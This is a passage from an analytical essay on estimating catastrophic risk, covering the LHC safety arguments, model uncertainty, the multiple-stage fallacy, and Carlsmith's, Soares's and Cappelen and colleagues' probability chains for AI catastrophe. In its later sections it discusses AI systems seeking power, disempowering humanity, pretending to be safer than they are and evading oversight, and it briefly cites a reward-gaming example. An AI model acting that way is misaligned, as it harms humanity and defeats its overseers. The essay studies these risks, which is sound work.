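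A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, had used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the analysis was flawed because it ignored the observation selection effect behind the anthropic shadow. Their correction lowered the upper bound on the risk to one in a trillion per year. If Thomas's case against the shadow is right, they may have been wrong about the flaw.

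For black holes at the LHC, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments in sequence:

1. Several physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when the ones made by cosmic rays are not. Known physics suggests that black holes which don't evaporate couldn't do this.
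3. If they were stable and neutral after all, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Using several arguments lowers the chance that they all fail. If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if they also shared an assumption with a one in a thousand chance of being false, that chance would rise to slightly over one in a thousand. Similarly, adding space settlements does less to prevent the loss of all of them if they share a risk.

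*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A first term that small can be ignored in the formula. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of failing and a disaster would then have a one in a million chance, the total is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times Mangano's upper limit.

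Ord and colleagues don't estimate the total. They work out how small the second term would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

P(X given not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000/6,500,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" grants for the sake of argument that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has only a one in 10,000 chance of failing. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if it does fail must then be below 0.15%, and much lower still if future generations are counted. The paper considers it too bold to assume the chance is that low without a substantial argument, and concludes that the safety report should not be the last word on the collider's safety.

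This is a good case for further analysis but weak evidence of danger. Even if the safety arguments failed, a disaster would require the collider to make black holes that survived, stayed inside the Earth and grew quickly. Someone who thought this combination had less than a 0.15% chance could accept the experiment under the 1,000-death limit. They would still have to defend that figure, and their defence might also contain a mistake. The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because survival was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

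### The coin in the pocket

Daniel's reply to AGB, that a coin from somebody's pocket might be biased, draws on this paper. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. The chance of 30 heads in a row is

0.999 × (1/2)³⁰ + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

or about one in a thousand, a million times the figure for a fair coin. To keep the answer near one in a billion, a person would need to be about 99.9999999% sure that the coin wasn't two-headed. Daniel thinks experience with coins might justify 99% or even 99.99%, but not that.

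The conditional probabilities become extreme as heads accumulate, which AGB's argument requires. The first toss has a 50.05% chance of being heads. After ten heads, the coin is about equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the chance of another head is 75%. After 29 heads, the chance that the next toss is a tail is about one in a million.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a person gives each model i a weight wᵢ, and survival has a probability sᵢ under that model. Since no term in the average can be negative,

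P(survival) ≥ wᵢ × sᵢ

for every model. This looks like averaging over unknown hazard rates, but the models can differ in form and need not share any parameters.

If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has about a one in five billion chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Someone who is 99% confident in this model but gives 1% to the model in which humanity has a one in six chance of reaching lasting safety must put the probability of survival at about 0.17% or more. To keep it below one in a million, they would have to give the second model less than six in a million. The overall probability of survival can therefore be extremely low only if it is extremely low under every model with appreciable weight.

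The bound also applies to catastrophe. Anyone who assigns a 10% probability to the constant-risk model must assign at least a 10% probability to humanity not lasting those 10,000 years. Extreme credences are still reasonable when the models give similar results. For example, almost all of them imply that a given person won't die in the next second.

### Correcting the whole product once

A correction for model error should apply to the final product of the conditional survival probabilities rather than to each factor separately, because a mistake in the basic argument usually affects every factor together. An unknown but constant hazard rate requires a mixture over possible rates for the same reason. Some errors, such as those in forecasts of each century's technology, vary from one century to the next.

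The form of the model can matter more than the data. Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) estimates the risk of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years using three forms of hazard model. One assumes a time of perils, one models which of several risks happens first, and in the third the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. All three use the natural-risk bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and a set of expert forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median estimates run from about 0.01 to 0.49, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one model.

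Giving 90% weight to an estimate of 0.01 and 10% to one of 0.49 yields 5.8%, of which 4.9 percentage points come from the second. Strictly, the average should use each model's mean, which can differ from its median. The lowest figure is also labeled "post-alignment", which suggests that it assumes people have already made advanced AI safe. If so, part of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about the world rather than from their mathematical form.

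### Near-certain doom

The formula also lowers predictions that catastrophe is almost certain. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, a person is 80% confident that it is sound, and they would put the risk at 20% if it weren't. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.832

or about 83%. The chance of survival has risen from 1% to nearly 17%, and most of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the argument stronger on its own terms would barely help. If it gave a 99.9999% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk would still be only 84%.

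The table shows the overall risk for other choices.

| Confidence that the argument is sound | 2% risk if it isn't | 20% risk if it isn't | 50% risk if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

If the risk is 20% when the argument fails, a person needs to be about 98.7% confident in the argument to reach an overall risk of 98%. Someone with a second, independent argument for doom should use a higher figure than 20%, because the second could still hold if the first failed.

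Even after allowing for model uncertainty, the risk is still a terrible 83%. The same adjustment can greatly raise a confident optimist's estimate. If they have 80% confidence in an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and would otherwise put it at 20%, their overall estimate should be 4.1%. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell complains that when other philosophers dismiss the risk from AI, it is often unclear whether they think it is negligible or think it should be ignored even if it isn't. For those who think it is negligible, the formula shows how confident they need to be. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20% must be at least 99.5% sure of their reassuring argument to keep the total below 0.1%.

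### What to believe if the argument fails

The results in these examples depend on P(X given not A), which is usually the hardest number to estimate. For this number, Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, proposes using the probability one would have given without the argument. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing, and the model is the only evidence. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and one would give the incumbent a 50% chance of winning without it, the incumbent's overall chance of winning is about 99.5%.

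On this approach, an argument that a person is 99% confident in can lower a probability at most a hundredfold, however small the resulting estimate. Alexander applies this to online commenters who had argued from cosmic rays that the chance of an LHC disaster was as low as 1 in 10²⁵. They overlooked the possibility that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while those made by the collider might not.

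Alexander's rule also explains why lotteries are different. Bob's chance of winning a fair lottery with a billion players is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but without more information it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion. The starting probability was already tiny, and the possibility of a mistake doesn't favour any particular outcome.

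People disagree about the starting probability of humanity's long-term survival. The neutral ways of spreading credence over hazard rates gave from 0.001% to 35% for another billion years. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in an argument that makes such long survival practically impossible, and falls back on their starting probability if the argument fails. A starting probability of 0.001% gives an overall chance of 0.0001%, while 35% gives 3.5%. Model uncertainty rules out the first answer only if there is independent reason to think 0.001% is too low.

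P(X given not A) also depends on how the argument fails. If the LHC safety case failed because of a misprint, the danger would be about the same as physicists had thought, but it would be greater if the case failed because small black holes don't evaporate. P(X given not A) should therefore be an average over the possible failures, weighted by how likely each one is. The starting probability is only a rough substitute for that average.

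### Whether every wild hypothesis gets some weight

If any argument might be wrong, it seems that nobody can rule out even that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows a mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the expected losses cancel. This works as practical advice, but it doesn't establish how small the probability of disaster is. It also works less well for a new experiment, because running the experiment creates possibilities that not running it doesn't.

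A stronger limit is that probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a credence of one in a thousand. If a theory has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, all its alternatives have to share that 0.1%. Most of them will get very little unless there is some reason to single them out.

Sandberg himself wrote on his blog (Anders3, 2008) that a difficulty remains when the stakes are global, because the set of barely possible risks is then so large and vague that there is no longer a rational way to tell which can be ignored. A related objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, and argues that this objection doesn't matter much for AI because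 the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is right about estimates such as 10%, but it doesn't show whether those estimates are sound.

Daniel asks how fundamentally one's best picture of the world would have to change before a hypothesis became reasonably likely. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, or for the philosopher's stone to exist, people would have to be wrong about basic physics, where high confidence is justified. A very long future seems compatible with physics and with plausible theories of technology, economics and cultural change, so Daniel gives it a much higher credence than an LHC disaster.

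This is a useful way to rank hypotheses, but it doesn't give them probabilities. Compatibility with physics is also a low standard, which even 30 heads in a row from a fair coin would meet. AGB mainly doubts that people will keep trying to reduce risk for so long, and we can learn little about that from physics.

The test can also fail when the basic theory is incomplete. In Kelvin's time, an Earth billions of years old seemed to contradict what physicists knew about heat. Anyone who applied the test by asking how fundamental a revision that age would require would have wrongly given it a very low credence. Conversely, the Castle Bravo nuclear explosion had about twice the highest predicted yield, although its designers needed no new physics to predict it correctly. Daniel's test works best where a theory has passed many checks under similar conditions, so it suits particle physics much better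 than estimates of whether a civilisation will last a billion years.

Daniel recognises that this sort of reasoning might prove too much in other cases, and he gives himself a 10% chance of changing his mind about it in a major way within two years. He is also about 90% confident that his credence in civilisation lasting a billion years will stay at or above 0.1% for the next ten years. A person's credence today should equal the credence they expect to have later, on average, so this commits him to at least 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.09%. That is ninety times AGB's figure, but well below the 1% that AGB was challenging.

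## Multiplying the steps towards an AI catastrophe

A premise chain multiplies probabilities just as a calculation of survival over several centuries does, but each factor is the probability of a step towards a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises about AI and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Joe Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks. Later writers have borrowed and disputed his premises, and some critics think the method itself made his estimate too low.

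### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it has a fairly accurate picture of what it could gain from power over people. The worry is that some of these systems will seek power in ways nobody intended because their objectives are flawed.

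| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
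| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. His 20% doubt about the second comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, each with little ability to plan, will do most of the work.

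The third and fifth premises lower the product most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet. He thinks that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. However, a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or competition might tempt somebody to deploy one they had doubts about. On the fifth, a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control, and damage on that scale could also frighten governments into acting.

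For the last premise, Carlsmith loosely follows Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He allows that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, if they choose to.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also says the numbers are unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Those totals imply averages of 46% and 86% per premise, so fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can produce a fortyfold disagreement about the result. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

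Much of the 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe is the chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070, or that nobody much wants to. The last four premises multiply to 9.9%. The AI agents that METR measures already carry out long tasks on their own, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. An updated estimate should also revisit the third premise, which Carlsmith put at 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. That reason is weaker if APS systems arrive decades early.

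### Later versions and Thorstad's criticism

Carlsmith cut the report to less than half its length for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its own claims alongside his premises and adds one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

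*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) cites a related argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In Dung's argument, which covers the period up to 2100, people become able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, they build it, some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI tries to take power, and it succeeds. Dung counts AI as capable only if it would succeed if it tried, so the last step is true almost by definition, whereas Carlsmith gave a similar step 40%. Dung's first step instead includes the uncertainty about whether AI would succeed, since it requires that people be able to build AI that would. Two people who agreed about everything could therefore assign very different probabilities to steps that sound alike.

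Thorstad argues against Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows what agents will do to get it. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, someone would have to show that many AI systems will care so little about such things that they are willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

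Thorstad thinks the usual examples of misalignment fall far short of this. In one, a very simple system was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick upright instead. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

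Asking for a stronger argument is fair, but the refusal is weak evidence. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting the behaviour people want, so a good answer may show only that a system can predict which answer people want.

Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubt has to multiply the premises' probabilities before averaging over that doubt. Suppose someone is evenly split on whether a strong form of instrumental convergence is true. If it is, they give the third premise 70%, and the fourth 80% given the third. If it isn't, they give 10% and 20%. The probability that both premises hold is then 56% in the first case and 2% in the second, which averages to 29%. Averaging each premise first gives 40% for the third, which is also Carlsmith's figure, and 50% for the fourth. Multiplying those averages gives 20%, which is too low because both premises are more likely in the same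 case.

This counts the same doubt twice. If the third premise turns out to be true, strong instrumental convergence is probably true as well, and the person's credence in it should rise from 50% to 87.5%. The fourth premise then has a probability of

0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.725

and the chance that both premises are true is 29%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake so regularly that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying a list of stages. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account of what goes wrong:

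1. People use probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how far they would change their minds if those stages had really happened.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so not every stage on the list has to happen.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, which means that a long enough list can push the chance of anything towards zero. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list.

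Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes Yudkowsky's main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Six such chances multiply to 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later writing that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

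A mixture shows how the forecast could go wrong even if 50% was a reasonable figure for each stage considered alone. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing any stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weaker one, with a 45% chance. His chance at any single stage was then 50%. But his chance of passing all six was

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.081

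or 8.1%, five times the figure from multiplying 50% by itself. After four successes, an observer should be 69% confident that he was the strong kind and give him a 68% chance of passing the last two stages, not far from the market's price.

The market price doesn't measure Silver's error exactly. Traders in March knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, including how many delegates he had won, while Silver in August could only suppose that he had passed them somehow. Raising just the combined probability of the last two stages to the market's 75% would have lifted the forecast from 1.6% to only 4.7%. Arbital also acknowledges that a single surprising result can't show that a low forecast was unreasonable.

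A better reason to think that 50% at every stage was too low is that the other candidates faced difficulties too, as the New England Complex Systems Institute points out in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*. If each of the 17 main Republican candidates had had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would have added up to 27%, although somebody had to win.

### How the number of steps affects the answer

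Yudkowsky's third error is easy to quantify. If someone never assigns a step more than a certain probability, the number of steps sets an upper limit on the final estimate, whatever the subject.

| Highest probability for any step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
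| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a ten-step catastrophe more than an 11% chance, even if it is nearly certain. To reach 90%, they would need to average about 99% per step. That sounds overconfident to people who have read about how often confident people are wrong, and Arbital suggests they are especially vulnerable to the fallacy. The market's 75% for Trump's last two stages corresponded to roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for the convention after that. Without a market, many people would have found those estimates rash.

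Multiplying many probabilities pushes each factor towards an extreme value, as AGB found for a billion years of survival, but here the writer partly chooses the number of factors. If Carlsmith splits a premise in two, each half should get a higher probability than the whole premise did.

A very small product can still be correct. Carlsmith's example of a justifiably long list of conditions is the prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Each event is unlikely and separate from the others, so the probability of all three is tiny.

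### Whether it is a fallacy

The chain rule is accepted, but people misapply it by choosing the wrong numbers or by treating the result as the chance of the final outcome. Yudkowsky knows this, but concludes that these errors are so hard to avoid that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology".

Yudkowsky singled out a post by Jeff Kaufman as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze a person after death and someone would later revive them. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote explained. For example, his figure for the company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He thought it unlikely that simulating the revived person on a computer would be too expensive, because a world that could do everything else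 on the list would probably have cheap computing. He had also considered other routes, such as repairing the body itself, which he gave less than 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough, so he was not looking for an excuse to reject it.

Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and then reason as if they had, and he takes his predictions less seriously for that reason. But he points out that Yudkowsky offers only two examples, one of them disputed, and that businesses use the method all the time. For example, a company predicts how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get past each step. In Kaufman's experience, this works much better than guessing the final share directly.

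That comparison supports the method only where people can count outcomes. A company sees thousands of visitors at each step and soon finds out if an estimate was wrong. Nobody will have a record of how often trillion-dollar AI disasters lead to the disempowerment of humanity, but a direct guess about AI catastrophe has no such record either. Carlsmith adds that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much it requires.

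Of the errors on Yudkowsky's list, the neglect of other routes probably does the least damage to Carlsmith's estimate. The full formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises) + P(catastrophe with some premise false)

Carlsmith mentions several ways the second term could be above zero. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident, or a system that doesn't count as APS might seek power. To double his 5.1% estimate, this term would also have to be 5.1%. A catastrophe of this kind is hardly possible in the 35% of cases where nobody can build APS systems by 2070, so its chance would have to be almost 9% in the cases where people can build them but a later premise fails. Carlsmith doesn't expect such cases to make up close to half of the total risk.

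Other routes to catastrophe matter more when the steps are very specific. If the fifth premise had required the AI systems to use an engineered virus, the product would have left out catastrophes caused by any other weapon.

Shared causes are harder to deal with. Carlsmith names a few that could link his premises, such as very rapid AI progress or a generally incompetent global response. If one of them is present, several premises become more likely together, as with Trump's strength as a candidate. He suggests making such a cause its own premise, while allowing for the outcome to happen without it. But he sees no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive or how well governments behave, so he doesn't expect every pair of premises to be strongly linked.

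### Adding up too many routes

The opposite error is to list many ways in which something could happen and add their probabilities. Suppose an outcome has twenty mutually exclusive possible causes, each with a 0.5% chance. The total is 10%. Someone who feels uncomfortable giving less than 2% to anything they take seriously will give each cause 2% and get a total of 40%.

Adding up the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe overstates the total risk if more than one route can happen. Ten routes with a 10% chance each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is about 65% if they are independent, and only 10% if they always happen together.

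Kaufman made this error himself. The first version of his cryonics model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't specified. He corrected it after a reader called Jim pointed this out. His case also shows how the two errors are connected, because exaggerating the ways cryonics could fail is the same as being too pessimistic about each step towards its success.

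With AI, people often make the error without adding any numbers. They say that things could go wrong in many different ways and leave readers to guess the total, so no one can check it.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives his own figures for a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

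| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 17 |

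The comparison shows how premise chains can help locate a disagreement. The largest part of the gap between the two men's estimates comes from their disagreement about what happens after somebody deploys a dangerous system. Very little comes from their views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, which one might otherwise have assumed was the main difference.

Part of that disagreement is about warnings. Soares thinks that few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so a survivable disaster may never come. If one does, he expects the world to fail to learn from it, as he thinks it failed to learn from COVID-19 about the dangers of virus research. Carlsmith points to the strong reactions to nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point and was considering a higher probability for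 his fifth premise, given the fourth. Doubling that probability to 80% would double his overall estimate to 10.3%.

Soares also objects to the method. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects this drift. He found a milder version of the problem in his own quick figures for the six premises, which were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. They multiply to 69% instead of 77%.

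If drift alone explained Carlsmith's numbers, his three-step estimate should have been about eight times his six-step estimate, but both were near 5%. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he had already settled on his six-step figures and tried to make the two versions agree.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares answers that this does not check the original estimate, since any one item on the list is enough for survival. Someone who gave each of six such items a 50% chance would be 98% confident of avoiding catastrophe.

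Soares sees catastrophe as the default and thinks many things have to go right to avoid it. As an example, he imagines that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers. He uses them to show that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it is framed as requiring many conditions, as Carlsmith framed catastrophe.

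Carlsmith replies that the answer then depends on whether humanity really needs all three, and he thinks it has some chance of surviving without them. Yudkowsky's first complaint also applies to the list, because the requirements are not independent. Researchers who took alignment seriously would probably make better use of their 20 years. Whichever format they choose, Soares needs reasons for thinking that each requirement is necessary, and Carlsmith needs reasons for his premises.

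### Checking a premise chain

Several simple checks can expose a bad chain, even for a reader with no firm view about AI.

1. Ask how anyone would know whether each step had happened. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too vague for a prediction market. His trillion-dollar threshold is fairly clear, but two people could both give 40% to safe systems being "much harder" to build and mean different things.
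2. For each step, suppose that all the earlier ones have happened, and ask what would best explain that. If one explanation would also make the later steps likely, calculate the whole product with and without it, then average the two results.
3. Split a step in two and see whether the total changes. Someone who gave Carlsmith's fifth premise 40%, but instinctively gave 50% to each half of it, would cut the final answer from 5.1% to 3.2%.
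4. Compare a long version with a shorter one that requires less. The shorter one can't be less likely. Carlsmith's three premises require no more than his six, but multiply to 4.6% instead of 5.1%. Here the difference is small enough to be rounding.
5. Write a chain for the opposite outcome. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's illustration would have 72.5% left over, though one or the other must happen. Either some of the steps aren't really necessary or some of the probabilities are too low.
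6. Look for general doubts that have crept into every step. Carlsmith says that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he talks to about AI already worry about it. These doubts pull in the same direction, and he tried to allow for them in his figures. Taking a tenth off one final answer lowers it by 10%, but taking a tenth off each of six premises lowers it by 47%.

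## Multiplying the ways of surviving AI

Carlsmith listed what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. It is also possible to list the ways humanity might escape one, and ask how likely they are all to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this with four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
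- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- Alignment: people build it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some of it does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Any one of these is enough for survival, so doom, as they call humanity's destruction by AI, requires all four to fail. By the chain rule,

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

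They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. The first head saves humanity, and only four tails in a row destroy it.

Cappelen and colleagues' definition of doom covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. By this definition, humanity would have survived if AI systems took over government but left people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably count most such worlds as catastrophes, since he gave 95% to the premise that it would be a catastrophe if nearly everyone permanently lost power. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, raises another borderline case, in which competition with AI leaves people alive but permanently badly off. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition omits this case,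 but they doubt that it is likely, because AI systems that reduced people's resources to subsistence level would have little reason to stop there.

The time frame is a few thousand years, which makes every survival story harder to believe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but doubt it could do so for millennia. A ban would have to last despite competition in which every country gains by breaking it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, but no accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years. On alignment, they expect AI systems to compete with people for resources and control. If a laboratory built an AI that flew off into space and left everyone alone, its engineers would then try to build one they could use. Oversight relies on fallible people and machines, and even small risks would add up over such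 a long time.

The stories can overlap, since governments might ban research that would have failed anyway, but this doesn't affect the calculation. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, someone is stranded on an island and two companies might each send a boat. The castaway can calculate the chance of rescue from the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second does if the first doesn't. If both boats arrive, it doesn't matter which one is counted as the rescuer.

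### From four probabilities to one

The table shows five sets of illustrative estimates from Cappelen and colleagues. Each figure is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
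| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four stories, this makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom 9⁴, or 6,561, times higher. Because the chances of failure are multiplied together, a small difference in the chance of success can have a large effect. Someone who gave every story a 99% chance of success would differ from the strong optimist by only a tenth on each one, but would put the chance of doom at one in 100 million, 10,000 times lower than the strong optimist's estimate.

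Two errors in the preprint remain in the published version. The note under the table multiplies the stories' chances of success instead of their chances of failure. Following it would give the strong optimist a 65.6% chance of doom and the pessimist 0.01%, which reverses the correct figures. The text also applies the factor of 6,561 to survival, but the strong optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.4%, a ratio of only 2.9. In a smaller error, the paper puts the chance of doom between 24% and 81% for a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). None of these errors affects the method, which the text describes correctly.

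### Whether doom is at least 5% likely

Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges to the survival stories rule out the strong optimist's figures, and that more moderate figures leave at least a 5% chance of doom. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, which leaves a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives. To keep the chance of doom below 5%, this person must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving humanity if powerful AI does arrive. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists have to be very confident in particular survival stories.

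If two survival stories each have a 50% chance of holding, given that any earlier ones have failed, together they give a 75% chance of survival. Assigning 53% to each of the four stories puts the probability of doom just below 5%, and assigning 69% to each puts it below 1%. Neither 53% nor 69% seems especially high for a single story. The case for a 5% probability of doom therefore depends on whether the challenges lower each story's chance to about half or less.

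Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, denies that they do this for alignment, arguing that the paper never supports its claim that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc notes that countries also have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries are deterred by rivals of comparable strength, which humans might not be to a superintelligent AI, and that several thousand years of rivalry between countries would be very dangerous too. They add that their challenges were meant only to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail.

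That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves open how far the probability should fall, which matters a lot. If the cultural plateau fan raised their probability of alignment from 20% to 60% and changed nothing else, their chance of doom would fall from 48% to 24%.

### How the framing changes the answer

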